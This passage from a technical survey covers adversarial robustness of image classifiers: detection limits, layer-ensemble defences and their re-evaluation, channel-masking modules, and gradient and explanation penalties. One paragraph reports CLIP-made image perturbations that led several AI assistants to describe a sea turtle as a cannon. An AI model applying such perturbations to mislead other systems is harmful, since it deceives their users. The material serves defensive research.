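Florian Tramèr gave a general reason for suspicion in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021). Suppose a classifier with a detector is robust on an image $x$ at budget $\varepsilon$. This means that it accepts $x$ and labels it correctly, and that it either rejects or correctly labels every image within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. From this system one can build a classifier that never rejects anything. Given an input $x'$ that an attacker has moved by at most $\varepsilon/2$ from $x$, the new classifier does the following:

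1. Search all images within $\varepsilon/2$ of $x'$ for one that the detector accepts.
2. Output the label of that image.

The search always finds an image, because $x$ itself lies within $\varepsilon/2$ of $x'$ and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is at most $\varepsilon/2 + \varepsilon/2 = \varepsilon$ away from $x$, and the detector has accepted it, so its label must be right.

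So a detector that is robust at 8/255 can be turned into a classifier that is robust at 4/255 without further training data. The classifier's search would take far too long to run in practice, so a fast robust detector could still exist where no fast robust classifier does. The argument is most useful for checking published claims. If a detector's reported results imply a far better classifier than anyone has trained, the most likely explanation is that the detector was tested against a weak attack. The same check applies to newer proposals such as *GradID* (2025), a detector based on the hypothesis that attacked images produce weight gradients of *lower* intrinsic dimension than natural ones.

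### A classifier that consults every layer

The most ambitious defence in this family, Fort and Lakshminarayanan's *Ensemble everything everywhere*, tries to recover the right label instead of rejecting the image. It builds on the finding, described earlier, that an attack on a network's final output barely affects linear probes on its intermediate layers. If the last layers predict "car" and most of the others still predict "dog", it seems natural to take a vote across the layers' predictions.

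They also attacked the probes one at a time. Each attack reduced accuracy at its target layer to zero, but attacks on early, middle, or late layers left the other two groups mostly unharmed. The network seemed to divide into these three groups, each with its own weaknesses.

The defence has three parts. The first changes the input. The classifier receives four copies of the image at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, scaled back up and stacked, with random noise, shifts and small changes in contrast and colour. The second is a linear classifier on each layer, which turns that layer's representation into class scores. The third, CrossMax, combines these scores in a way that should stop one fooled layer from outvoting the rest:

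1. From each layer's scores, subtract that layer's highest score.
2. From each class's scores, subtract the highest score that any layer now gives that class.
3. For each class, take the third-highest remaining score across the layers, and predict the class for which this is largest.

In this made-up example, an attack has turned a dog into a car in the last layer only:

| Layer | Dog, car, cat: original scores | After step 1 | After step 2 |
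|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 4, 2, 3 | 0, −2, −1 | 0, −2, 0 |
| Middle | 5, 2, 3 | 0, −3, −2 | 0, −3, −1 |
| Late | 6, 1, 2 | 0, −5, −4 | 0, −5, −3 |
| Last | 2, 20, 1 | −18, 0, −19 | −18, 0, −18 |

Averaging the original scores gives 4.25 for dog, 6.25 for car and 2.25 for cat, so one fooled layer is enough to make the prediction "car". The third-highest scores after step 2 are 0 for dog, −3 for car and −3 for cat, so CrossMax predicts "dog". To change that prediction, an attacker would have to fool several layers.

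Fort and Lakshminarayanan combined three classifiers built on hidden layers, without adversarial training, and reported about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 at 8/255 under the version of AutoAttack for randomised models. The CIFAR-100 result was more than five points above the best adversarially trained model. A single classifier reached 53% on CIFAR-10 and 46% on CIFAR-100. Some of the CIFAR-10 tests used only 128 images.

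Two other findings made the result more credible. Attacks with large budgets produced changes that people could recognise, such as an added edge that divided a pear into two apples, and many researchers associate such changes with robustness. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also tested for gradient masking by replacing the third-highest score with a plain average in a CIFAR-100 model with light adversarial training. Robust accuracy fell from 57.8% to 39.1%, but they thought masking would have caused a larger drop.

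### The re-evaluation

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) found severe gradient masking in the defence. When they plotted the loss around an image, it was full of spikes, and most of the spikes disappeared once they fixed the random changes to the input. They also used the test of Zimmermann and colleagues, which plants adversarial examples to check whether an attack can find them. The attack in the original evaluation found only 60% of them, so it was too weak to measure the defence's robustness.

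CrossMax caused much of the trouble because its output for each class depends on whichever layer ranks third, and that layer can change with every small step the attacker takes. The evaluators therefore computed their attacks on a copy of the network that averages the layers' scores, then tested the resulting images on the real defence. They also averaged gradients over many random draws. The table shows robust accuracy at 8/255 on 100 test images. From the plain PGD attack onward, each row adds to the attack in the row above it.

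| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Computed on the averaging copy | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps and draws, different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Using whichever of this attack and a second one worked better on each image lowered the figures slightly further, to 10.9% and 13.6%. These numbers are rough because they come from 100 images, but a drop of 51 points on CIFAR-10 is far too large to be sampling error. Every technique in the table was already known.

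The evaluators trained their models with the designers' released code. The combination of three classifiers behind the 72% claim was not public, so the evaluators did not attack it. But it uses the same components, and there is no obvious reason why averaging scores and random draws would stop working against it.

### A bug in the attack

The first version of the evaluation wrongly reported robust accuracy near zero. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds, and each round limited the perturbation to 8/255 from the previous round's output instead of from the original image. The total change could therefore reach about 16/255 after two rounds and 160/255 after 20, enough to obscure the photograph with noise.

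Fort discovered the error in December 2024, and the evaluators acknowledged it within days. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes the bug and reports a preliminary robust accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100, based on Fort's own correctly bounded attack on a stronger model that used all 54 layers. The corrected evaluation followed, and its figures are in the table. The evaluators now save the attacked images to disk and check them with a separate program.

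The two sides disagree about whether the true figure for CIFAR-100 is 14% or somewhat over 20%, but either figure is less than half of the original 48% and well below the 42.7% of the best adversarially trained model.

Fort also questioned whether all the successful attacks should count as failures of the model. He showed a lecture audience two attacked images, a house that the model now classified as a road and a sea that it classified as a mountain, and gave them a short list of labels to choose from. Most of the audience chose the same labels as the model. His point is fair for those two images, but two examples cannot show how often this happens. Zhang and colleagues found that some perturbations in their own attacked images were interpretable, while others did not seem to be.

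### Why the layers agreed once an attacker asked them to

The probe results were correct for ordinary attacks. These attacks target only the final output, so the attacker gains nothing by changing the prediction of a probe on layer 20, and that prediction mostly stays the same. Once the defence uses layer 20's prediction to classify the input, the attacker has a reason to change it, and averaging the layers' scores provides a gradient for changing all of them together.

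Separate weaknesses in different layers also protect a network less than one might expect. Suppose that fooling the early, middle and late layers requires moving the image in three perpendicular directions. An attacker with a fixed ℓ2 budget can combine all three equally, which still moves the image $1/\sqrt{3}$, or 58%, as far in each direction as using the whole budget on one. Fooling all the layers therefore takes a perturbation less than twice as large as fooling one group. An ordinary network fails at a small fraction of the standard budget, so the larger perturbation would still fit within it.

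Fort and Lakshminarayanan's own results already suggested this. In a test without the multi-resolution input, they averaged the predictions of all the layers and attacked the average, which lost its robust accuracy at around 3/255, about where the last layer alone did. Perturbations well under half the standard budget could therefore fool the layers together, and CrossMax mainly made such perturbations harder to find.

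Fort and Lakshminarayanan also suggested using disagreement between layers to detect adversarial examples. The same reasoning applies here, since an attacker who can make the layers agree on the wrong class will evade the detector.

### Uses that survive

Zhang and colleagues still think the multi-resolution idea is useful outside worst-case robustness. They say it gives informative visualisations and a simple way to generate and edit pictures using CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. The method represents the change to the image as a sum of changes at many resolutions and adjusts them all at once. The results look like the described scene, whereas changing only the full-resolution pixels produces noise.

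Fort and Lakshminarayanan also credit it with better attacks. They used open copies of CLIP to alter a photograph of a sea turtle by up to 30/255, and GPT-4, Bing Copilot and Claude 3 Opus then described a cannon. Gemini Advanced still described a turtle at 30/255, but described a cannon when the change reached 70/255.

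## Masking and reweighting channels by their importance

A defence can also edit a network's hidden layers. If an attack works by activating channels that the correct class does not rely on, the network could weaken those channels before it computes its answer. All the defences below combine this idea with adversarial training, so they have to be compared with a network that uses adversarial training alone.

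### Which channels an attack activates

Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing*, compared normally trained and adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10. For each image, they averaged each of the 512 channels in the last hidden layer over all positions, using both the clean image and a copy attacked with 20 steps of PGD (PGD-20).

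In normally trained networks, attacked images activated the channels more strongly and more evenly than clean images did. To measure evenness, the researchers counted how often each channel's activation exceeded 1% of the strongest channel's across images of one class. Under attack, the class's usual channels passed this threshold less often, and channels that its clean images rarely activated passed it more often. Adversarial training removed most of the difference in strength, but attacks still activated roughly 150 of the rarely activated channels.

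Their remedy, channel-wise activation suppressing (CAS), attaches a small linear classifier to a late layer and trains it together with the network. This classifier has a weight $M_{k,c}$ for each channel $k$ and class $c$. CAS multiplies each channel's activations $f_k$ by the channel's weight for one class:

$$\tilde f_k = M_{k,c}\, f_k$$

During training, $c$ is the correct label. At test time the correct label is unknown, so $c$ is the class that the added classifier predicts. If $c$ is "cat" and a channel has an activation of 2 and a "cat" weight of 0.05, the next layer receives 0.1. Sparse layers such as k-winners-take-all also suppress channels, but they keep the largest activations regardless of which class those activations support.

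CAS raised accuracy under PGD-20 from 46.50% to 48.88% and clean accuracy from 84.27% to 86.79%. When the researchers kept the added classifier but left out the multiplication, accuracy under PGD-20 was 44.20%, so the extra classifier alone does not explain the gain.

Some of the other scores seem to overstate robustness. Bai and colleagues also combined CAS with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between the network's predictions for clean and attacked copies of an image. They tested the combination with the C&W attack, which here means PGD on the margin between the correct logit and the highest other logit. CAS raised accuracy under this attack from 50.90% to 67.17%, but under AutoAttack only from 47.46% to 48.38%. Most of the 16-point gain therefore came from making the C&W attack less effective.

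### Attacking the added classifier

Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *CIFS*, tested CAS with attacks that also target the added classifiers. Their attacker maximises a weighted mix of the final loss and the added classifiers' losses, and tries several weightings. They used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with two CAS modules and 100 steps of PGD.

An attack on the final output alone raised the network's accuracy from its clean level of 86.73% to 88.24%. With the weighting used in training, the attack reduced accuracy to 50.62%. An attack on one of the two added classifiers reduced it to 43.22%, below the 44.72% of the same network without CAS.

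The way CAS is trained probably explains this. During training, the later layers always receive activations multiplied by the correct class's weights, so they can learn to recognise the label from the weights instead of from the image. At test time, their output would then mostly match the added classifier's prediction. An attack on the final output has trouble changing that prediction, because switching from one class's weights to another's is a sudden jump with no useful gradient. An attack directly on the added classifier doesn't have to go through this switch.

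### CIFS: rating channels by their gradients

Yan and colleagues also objected that CAS had not been shown to suppress the right channels. They defined a channel's relevance to a class as the gradient of the class's logit with respect to the channel's activation. In the last hidden layer of ResNet-18, this gradient is the channel's weight in the output layer. A channel with negative relevance lowers the class's logit when it becomes more active.

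After adversarial training, attacked images still activated many negatively relevant channels much more than clean images did. The network was also far more robust on some classes than on others, with accuracy under PGD-20 of 69.0% for automobiles but 16.7% for cats. The most active channels tended to be the most relevant ones for automobiles, but not for cats.

Channel-wise importance-based feature selection (CIFS) tries to produce this match in every class. At each layer where the researchers insert it, it works as follows:

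1. A probe makes a first prediction from the hidden representation.
2. CIFS adds up the probe's two highest logits and computes the gradient of the sum with respect to each channel.
3. It turns each gradient into a non-negative multiplier.
4. It multiplies the channels by these numbers and passes them to the next layer.

If $z$ is the hidden representation, $p_i$ is the probe's logit for class $i$, and $\delta$ shifts all the values in a channel by the same amount, the relevances are

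$$g = \nabla_\delta \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{top 2}} p_i(z+\delta)\,\Big|_{\delta=0}$$

Suppose the probe is linear, there are only three channels, and the two leading classes are cat and dog. The last two columns show the multipliers from two of the functions that Yan and colleagues tried:

| Channel | Weight for cat | Weight for dog | Relevance | Sigmoid multiplier | Softmax multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
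| A | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.8 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

The sigmoid acts almost like a switch that turns off negatively relevant channels. The softmax also favours the most relevant channels over the moderately relevant ones. Accuracy under PGD-20 rose from 46.64% to 49.87% with the sigmoid and to 51.23% with the softmax.

CIFS uses the top two classes because an attacked image's correct class often ranks second. Under a PGD-20 attack, the plain network ranked the correct class first on 46.62% of images and in the top two on 71.71%. When CIFS used only the top class, any attack that fooled the probe also fooled the whole network. With two classes, an attack on the probes reduced their accuracy to 48.72% but the network's only to 54.96%, so the later layers corrected some of the probes' mistakes.

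This makes CIFS harder than CAS to break by attacking its probes. Under the full range of weightings, CIFS kept 48.70% accuracy against PGD with 100 steps, four points more than the plain network. The researchers also ran a shortened AutoAttack, using two of its methods on 2,000 images. Accuracy under this attack was 44.00% for the plain network, 42.70% with CAS and 46.20% with CIFS.

However, these comparisons all use networks from the end of training. Adversarially trained networks often become less robust late in training as they overfit to the attacks on their training images. CIFS mostly prevents this decline, but saving the network at its most robust point also avoids it. When Yan and colleagues compared the best versions from each training run, the plain ResNet-18 had 49.47% accuracy against the 100-step attack and the CIFS version had 49.76%. For a larger network, WideResNet-28-10,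 the plain version had 54.17% and the CIFS version had 52.03%.

CIFS also reduced the accuracy of a TRADES-trained ResNet-18 from 48.83% to 43.65%. This suggests that suppressing negatively relevant channels is not a general defense, since its effect depends so much on how the network was trained.

### Activation moves between classes

CAS and CIFS both require training a new network. Kulkarni and Weng (2024), in *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense*, instead apply masks to an already trained network. They ranked the channels by their importance to each class and measured how attacks changed the average activation of the top channels. This analysis extends the experiments with Network Dissection, which had linked attacks to changes in individual units' peak activations.

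They ran 50-step PGD on five adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. When the attack succeeded, the correct class's channels became 33% less active on average, while those of the wrongly predicted class became 33% more active. Other channels changed by less than 1% on average. The drop in the correct class's channels ranged from 18% in one network to 63% in another.

When the attack failed, the correct class's channels lost even more activation, 48% on average. A weaker signal for the correct class is therefore not enough to cause an error if no other class gains activation. The researchers concluded that a defence should stop activation from shifting to the wrong class's channels.

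But as with the units that Bau and colleagues examined, the shift may only be a late effect of a failure that began in earlier layers, because the output layer computes its scores from these channels.

### Two ways to rank the channels

The Interpretability-Guided Defense keeps only the channels that matter most to one class. Kulkarni and Weng tried two ways of choosing them. Leave-one-out ranking removes channel $j$ and measures how much the logit of class $c$ falls, averaged over training images of that class:

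$$\Delta_c^{[j]} = \mathbb{E}_{x \,:\, y=c}\left[f_c(x) - f_c^{[j]}(x)\right]$$

Here $f_c^{[j]}$ is the logit for class $c$ without channel $j$. In the last hidden layer of ResNet-18, a channel's importance equals its output weight for the class times its average activation on the class's images, so the ranking uses only the output layer's weights and inputs.

The alternative ranking uses CLIP's scores for how well each training image matches a class name such as "cat". A channel ranks high for "cat" if its activations follow these scores closely across the images. Ranking 512 channels this way takes about two minutes, versus 28 for leave-one-out. The CLIP-based ranking is less accurate when there are many classes, because more channels then matter to several classes.

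The defence then runs the network twice. The first pass predicts a class, and the second pass masks the last hidden layer to match that prediction. If $m_c$ is a list with a 1 for each of the 50 channels most important to class $c$ and a 0 for each of the others, the mask $w$ is

$$\hat y = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{f(x+v)}{0.01}\right), \qquad w = \sum_c \hat y_c\, m_c$$

Dividing the logits by 0.01 makes $\hat y$ almost all-or-nothing, so $w$ is practically the mask of a single class.

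The term $v$ is random noise, which the defence needs because an attack can change the first pass's prediction. If the first pass predicts "dog" for a photograph of a cat, the mask keeps the dog channels and removes most of the evidence for "cat". Kulkarni and Weng therefore add noise with a standard deviation of 4/255 to the image in the first pass. They call this randomized smoothing, which normally means averaging over many noisy copies, but they use only one.

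### What the ablation isolates

To see which parts of the defence matter, Kulkarni and Weng switched them on and off in a WideResNet already trained with TRADES-AWP, which perturbs the network's weights as well as its inputs during training. They tested each version with AutoAttack and with a set of nine attacks, counting an image as a failure if any of the nine succeeded. Six of the nine computed the perturbation on the network without the defence and applied it to the defended network.

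| Mask | Noise in first pass | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Worst case over nine attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 85.36% | 56.17% | 56.12% |
| None | Yes | 84.93% | 56.19% | 56.14% |
| Random channels | Yes | 85.33% | 56.20% | 56.15% |
| CLIP ranking | No | 85.09% | 59.00% | 56.12% |
| CLIP ranking | Yes | 84.98% | 60.26% | 57.46% |
| Leave-one-out ranking | No | 85.33% | 58.59% | 56.12% |
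| Leave-one-out ranking | Yes | 85.17% | 59.61% | 57.88% |

Without noise, the CLIP ranking seems to gain almost three points under AutoAttack, but the gain disappears in the worst case. An attacker can ignore the mask and fool the original network, and the masked pass then repeats the mistake. Standard AutoAttack did not find this attack because it targeted both passes together, which made its search harder.

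With noise, 1.34 points of the gain remain. Noise alone and random masks with noise add almost nothing, so the ranking contributes to the gain. Random masks kept only 50 of 640 channels yet barely changed clean accuracy. The evidence for each class therefore seems to be spread over many channels, so a random mask rarely changes the second pass's prediction. A ranked mask favours whichever class the first pass chose. If the noise moves an attacked image back across the class boundary, the ranked mask can preserve that correction in the final prediction.

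On this account, the mask helps by passing information from the first pass to the second, whereas the original idea was that it blocks a harmful shift in activation.

The remaining gain may also be too high. For leave-one-out ranking, Kulkarni and Weng report a worst case of 57.88% across nine attacks, but 57.32% for one of those attacks alone. If the figures come from the same run, the worst case cannot be higher than the result for any single attack. If the lower figure is right, the gain is at most 1.20 points instead of 1.76.

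The attacks could also be stronger. Dividing the logits by 0.01 makes them 100 times larger, which can hide gradients from an attacker. If the leading class is ahead by 0.5 before the division, the runner-up's share of the mask is about 10⁻²², so an attack on the whole defence gets almost no gradient for changing the mask. With the CLIP ranking, the attack that averaged gradients over 20 random draws left 61.41% accuracy. A targeted attack computed on the undefended network was more effective, leaving 57.53%, even though it ignored the noise.

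An attacker could combine their advantages by attacking the original network while averaging over noisy copies of the image, so that the perturbation reliably fools the first pass. None of the nine attacks does this, but Kulkarni and Weng checked for gradient masking in other ways. They found, for example, that black-box attacks were weaker than white-box ones and that accuracy fell below 1% at a budget of 32/255.

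The worst-case test was still far stricter than the usual one. CAAA, an earlier defence that adds a counter-perturbation to each image, had 75.51% accuracy under AutoAttack on one ResNet-18 but 52.45% in the worst case, the same as the network had without it. The Interpretability-Guided Defense raised worst-case accuracy by 0.9 to 1.8 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 0.6 to 3.0 on CIFAR-100 and 0.6 to 0.9 on ImageNet. It requires no training and adds no learned parameters, but it doubles the time needed to classify an image.

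### Repairing channels instead of silencing them

A mask also discards any useful information in the channels it removes. This could reduce accuracy if Ilyas and colleagues are right that non-robust features help to predict the label. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2023) argue in *Feature Separation and Recalibration for Adversarial Robustness* that even the activations that cause errors contain useful cues. Their module, FSR, splits a layer's activations into robust and non-robust parts. Small additional networks adjust the non-robust part to recover the cues, and the module then recombines the two parts.

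Kim and colleagues report that FSR improves the robustness of adversarial training by up to 8.57%, but some gains are much smaller. On CIFAR-100, FSR raised ResNet-18's worst-case accuracy over a set of attacks from 22.46% to 22.95%, while clean accuracy fell from 59.25% to 58.23%.

In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) question how much of FSR's effect comes from separating the features. They point out that FSR's adjustment networks are not fundamentally different from other parts of the classifier, so FSR may help partly by making the network bigger.

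Their own module, A3, has fewer parameters. A learned 512 × 512 matrix reads the average activation of each channel and produces a mask $m$ that marks some channels with values near 1 and the rest with values near 0. Let $s_1$ be the total size of all the activations and $s_2$ the total in the marked channels. A3 computes a scaling factor $r_k$ for each channel:

$$q = \frac{\ln(1+s_2)}{\ln(1+s_1)}, \qquad r_k = q\,m_k + (1-q)(1-m_k)$$

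It can then weaken or strengthen each channel's activations $z_k$:

$$z_k^{\text{att}} = (1-r_k)\,z_k, \qquad z_k^{\text{amp}} = (1+r_k)\,z_k$$

If $s_1$ is 1,000 and the marked channels account for half of it, $q$ is about 0.9. Attenuation then multiplies the marked channels by 0.1 and the others by 0.9, while amplification multiplies the marked channels by 1.9 and the others by 1.1.

The network uses only the attenuated version at test time. During training, the amplified version serves as a negative example. One added loss penalises the network if the attenuated version has a larger error on attacked images than the amplified version has on clean ones. Another pulls the attenuated logits for clean and attacked copies of an image together and pushes them away from the amplified logits.

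A3 receives no information about which channels are harmful, and it doesn't measure their relevance to a class as CIFS does. Its mask still learned to separate the channels in a meaningful way. Clean accuracy was 85.04% when the marked channels were deleted completely and 32.40% when only those channels were kept. Under AutoAttack, accuracy was 46.55% with complete deletion and 47.28% with attenuation, a difference that slightly supports Kim and colleagues' argument.

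### The modules on the same network

Gonçalves and colleagues tested all the trained modules on the same adversarially trained ResNet-18. They also included FTA2C, a later refinement of FSR. They did not report how many parameters CAS and CIFS add.

| Module | Added parameters | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 85.04% | 49.12% | 44.28% |
| CAS | not reported | 82.45% | 50.02% | 43.40% |
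| CIFS | not reported | 80.62% | 51.30% | 43.65% |
| FSR | 1.26 million | 82.78% | 51.45% | 45.92% |
| FTA2C | 10.71 million | 82.35% | 52.03% | 45.42% |
| A3 | 0.27 million | 84.37% | 58.66% | 47.28% |

Gonçalves and colleagues tested the modules on every combination of two architectures, three datasets and three forms of adversarial training. Every module improved scores more under PGD-20 than under AutoAttack. CAS and CIFS raised scores under PGD-20, but under AutoAttack they scored lower than the network without a module in all 18 combinations. Under AutoAttack, FSR scored higher than the plain network in 14 combinations, and A3 scored higher in all 18, by 0.9 to 4.3 points.

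These results come from the developers of a competing module, and they conflict with some earlier ones. Bai and colleagues found that CAS improved the best version of their network from 46.58% to 47.40% under AutoAttack, and Yan and colleagues found a gain of 2.2 points for CIFS in their shortened test. But Yan and colleagues also found that CAS made the network less robust, so more than one group has found evidence against CAS.

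The number of added parameters does not explain the ranking. FTA2C almost doubles the network's original 11.17 million parameters but gains less than FSR, while A3 adds the fewest parameters of the three and gains the most. FSR may still benefit from its extra layers, but the comparison can't test this without an ordinary block of the same size as a control.

### How much A3's module does at test time

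Ablations of A3 suggest that its training losses matter more than its channel mask. When Gonçalves and colleagues trained a network with A3 and then switched the module off for testing, accuracy under AutoAttack was 46.72%, which preserves about four-fifths of the three-point gain. When they trained without the loss that compares attenuated and amplified errors, accuracy was 45.41% even with the module on.

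The module's position also matters less than we would expect if it worked through class-specific channels. Moving it from the last block of layers to the first, where channels respond to simple local patterns, reduced accuracy under AutoAttack only from 47.28% to 47.02%. Placing it in the third block gave 44.75%. The researchers' explanation is that early placement disturbs low-level features, but this doesn't explain why accuracy was higher with the module in the first block than in the third.

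Switching the module on at test time adds 7.1 points under PGD-20, but only 0.7 under C&W and 0.6 under AutoAttack. Most of its apparent benefit under PGD-20 therefore comes from making that attack less effective. Gonçalves and colleagues found none of the usual signs of gradient masking, but they did not report an attack designed for A3. A simple attack of this kind would compute perturbations with the module off and apply them with it on, as the most effective attacks on the Interpretability-Guided Defense did.

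## Changing the training objective: explanation penalties and hidden-layer attacks

Most of the A3 module's benefit came from its training losses, so researchers may be able to keep the architecture and change only the training objective. Some have added a penalty that makes the network's explanations smoother, more stable or closer to what a person would point to. Others have extended adversarial training to the hidden layers. The explanation penalties are the most direct test of whether interpretability brings robustness, because they act on the explanations themselves.

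### Penalising the input gradient

The simplest explanation of a classifier's output is its input gradient, which shows how much the loss changes when each pixel value changes slightly. Attackers use the same gradient. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, suspected that noisy explanations and adversarial examples were therefore symptoms of one problem. Explanation tools often smooth the gradient before displaying it, which may hide a real sensitivity to background pixels. Ross and Doshi-Velez instead trained the network itself to have a smoother gradient:

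$$\min_\theta \; L(f_\theta(x), y) + \lambda\, \|\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x), y)\|_2^2$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Minimising the penalty requires differentiating the gradient, a technique Drucker and Le Cun introduced in 1992 as double backpropagation.

A first-order approximation shows why this should help. For a small perturbation $\delta$, the loss changes by about $\delta \cdot \nabla_x L$. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the one-step sign attack makes this change as large as possible, so

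$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta) \;\approx\; L(x) + \varepsilon\, \|\nabla_x L(x)\|_1$$

Suppose the loss has a gradient of 0.01 with respect to each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. The gradient's ℓ1 norm is then 30.7, and an attack that can change each value by up to 8/255 can raise the loss by about 0.96. This would lower the probability the network gives the correct class from 90% to 34%. If the gradients were a tenth as large, the probability would fall only to 82%.

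The approximation is reliable only close to the image. If the loss curves upward further out, an attacker can increase the loss by much more than the gradient-based estimate.

Ross and Doshi-Velez tested the penalty on small networks that classify digits and letters. The penalised networks withstood attacks computed on other networks, often better than networks trained on one-step attacks did. But they seemed vulnerable to white-box attacks, which are the relevant test. In a pilot study with 11 people, the attacks on penalised networks looked more meaningful. When attacks on MNIST networks were not tightly limited in how much they could change an image, people picked the attacker's target as the most plausible label for 16.4% of the images made to fool the penalised network, compared with 2.0% for an ordinary network.

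Later attempts also fell well short of adversarial training on large datasets, until Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) closed most of the gap on ImageNet in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*. They trained a Swin transformer on unaltered images only and penalised the ℓ1 norm of the input gradient, the norm in the approximation for ℓ∞ attacks. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack.

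| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial training | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

The gap between the last two rows widens from 0.4 to 4.5 points as the budget grows, which is expected if the first-order approximation becomes less accurate. The adversarially trained model was trained specifically for the 4/255 budget, so it might do better at the smaller budgets if it were trained on them. The penalty needs about 63% as much computation as adversarial training with three PGD steps.

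Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trace much of the poorer performance of earlier attempts to the activation function. The slope of the ReLU function jumps from 0 to 1 where its input turns positive. Double backpropagation doesn't account for that jump, so gradient descent on the penalty may fail. On a ResNet-50 with ReLU, training with the penalty gave 6.82% robust accuracy and severely reduced clean accuracy too. With GELU, a similar function whose slope changes gradually, robust accuracy was 30.00%. Switching from ReLU to GELU raised the robust accuracy of adversarial training only from 31.60% to 32.64%.

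However, a small gradient does not prove robustness. In an ordinary ResNet-50, the gradient's ℓ1 norm averaged about 3,000, but it averaged only 0.03 on the 0.25% of images where a ten-step PGD attack failed. AutoAttack fooled the network on all of those images. Their gradients were small because of gradient masking, most likely caused by very confident predictions. The Swin result is more credible because it comes from AutoAttack, which includes a search without gradients, and because accuracy under PGD fell towards zero as the attack budget grew.

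### Keeping the explanation stable under attack

A different penalty discourages changes in explanations under attack. In *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification*, Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020) show that an attack that changes a network's prediction from "monkey" to "fish" also changes the network's explanation for each label. They asked whether preventing the change in explanation would prevent the error.

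Their explanations are class activation maps, which show how much each region of the image contributes to a class. Let $A_{k,i}$ be the activation of channel $k$ at position $i$ in the last convolutional layer, and $w_k^c$ the output layer's weight from that channel to class $c$. With $u$ positions, the map and its sum are

$$I_i(x,c) = \frac{1}{u}\sum_k w_k^c A_{k,i}, \qquad \sum_i I_i(x,c) = f_c(x)$$

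where $f_c(x)$ is the logit for class $c$. Earlier researchers had found attacks that fooled the classifier while leaving its explanation nearly unchanged, but they had compared the maps for a single class. An attacker can leave the "monkey" map alone and build up the "fish" map instead. Boopathy and colleagues therefore measured the discrepancy for both the correct class $y$ and the attacker's class $y'$:

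$$D(x,x') = \tfrac12\Big(\|I(x,y)-I(x',y)\|_1 + \|I(x,y')-I(x',y')\|_1\Big)$$

They proved that any successful attack has to produce a discrepancy of at least half the original margin between the two classes:

$$D(x,x') \;\ge\; \tfrac12\big(f_y(x)-f_{y'}(x)\big)$$

The proof is short:

1. The ℓ1 distance between two maps is at least the difference between their sums, and the sums are logits. The "monkey" maps therefore differ by at least $f_y(x)-f_y(x')$, and the "fish" maps by at least $f_{y'}(x')-f_{y'}(x)$.
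2. Adding these gives the original margin, $f_y(x)-f_{y'}(x)$, plus $f_{y'}(x')-f_y(x')$.
3. The attack succeeded, so the attacked image's "fish" logit is at least as high as its "monkey" logit, and the added term cannot be negative.

For example, if an image's logits are 8 for monkey and 3 for fish, every attack that changes the prediction to fish produces a discrepancy of at least 2.5, however large its budget. If the network's discrepancy on that image always stays below 2.5, no attack can make it classify the image as fish.

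The bound holds for any explanation map whose entries add up to the logit, even a useless one that puts the whole logit in the top left corner. The bound therefore links robustness to stable logits. Stable explanations help because they imply stable logits, whether or not people can understand the maps.

In training, the defender does not know which class an attacker will choose. Boopathy and colleagues replaced the term for $y'$ with an average over all the wrong classes, weighted by the probabilities the network gives them on the perturbed image. If $\tilde D$ is the resulting measure, the objective is

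$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L(f_\theta(x),y) + \gamma \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} \tilde D(x,x+\delta)\right]$$

They call this method Int. A variant, Int2, chooses the perturbation that most raises the classification loss and then penalises the discrepancy it causes. Both apply the classification loss only to clean images, which is why the researchers describe them as robust training through interpretation alone. But both search for a worst-case perturbation at every step, so they closely resemble adversarial training and differ mainly in how they use the perturbed image.

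The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD with 200 steps. The networks that trained against attacks used a budget of 8/255.

| Training | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 10/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.5% | 7.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Adversarial training | 72.0% | 48.5% | 17.0% | 8.5% |
| TRADES | 76.5% | 46.0% | 17.0% | 10.0% |
| Discrepancy for the correct class only | 68.5% | 36.0% | 6.5% | 2.5% |
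| Int | 73.5% | 48.5% | 27.0% | 21.0% |
| Int2 | 69.0% | 46.5% | 29.0% | 22.0% |
| Int2 with adversarial training | 68.0% | 48.5% | 33.5% | 28.5% |

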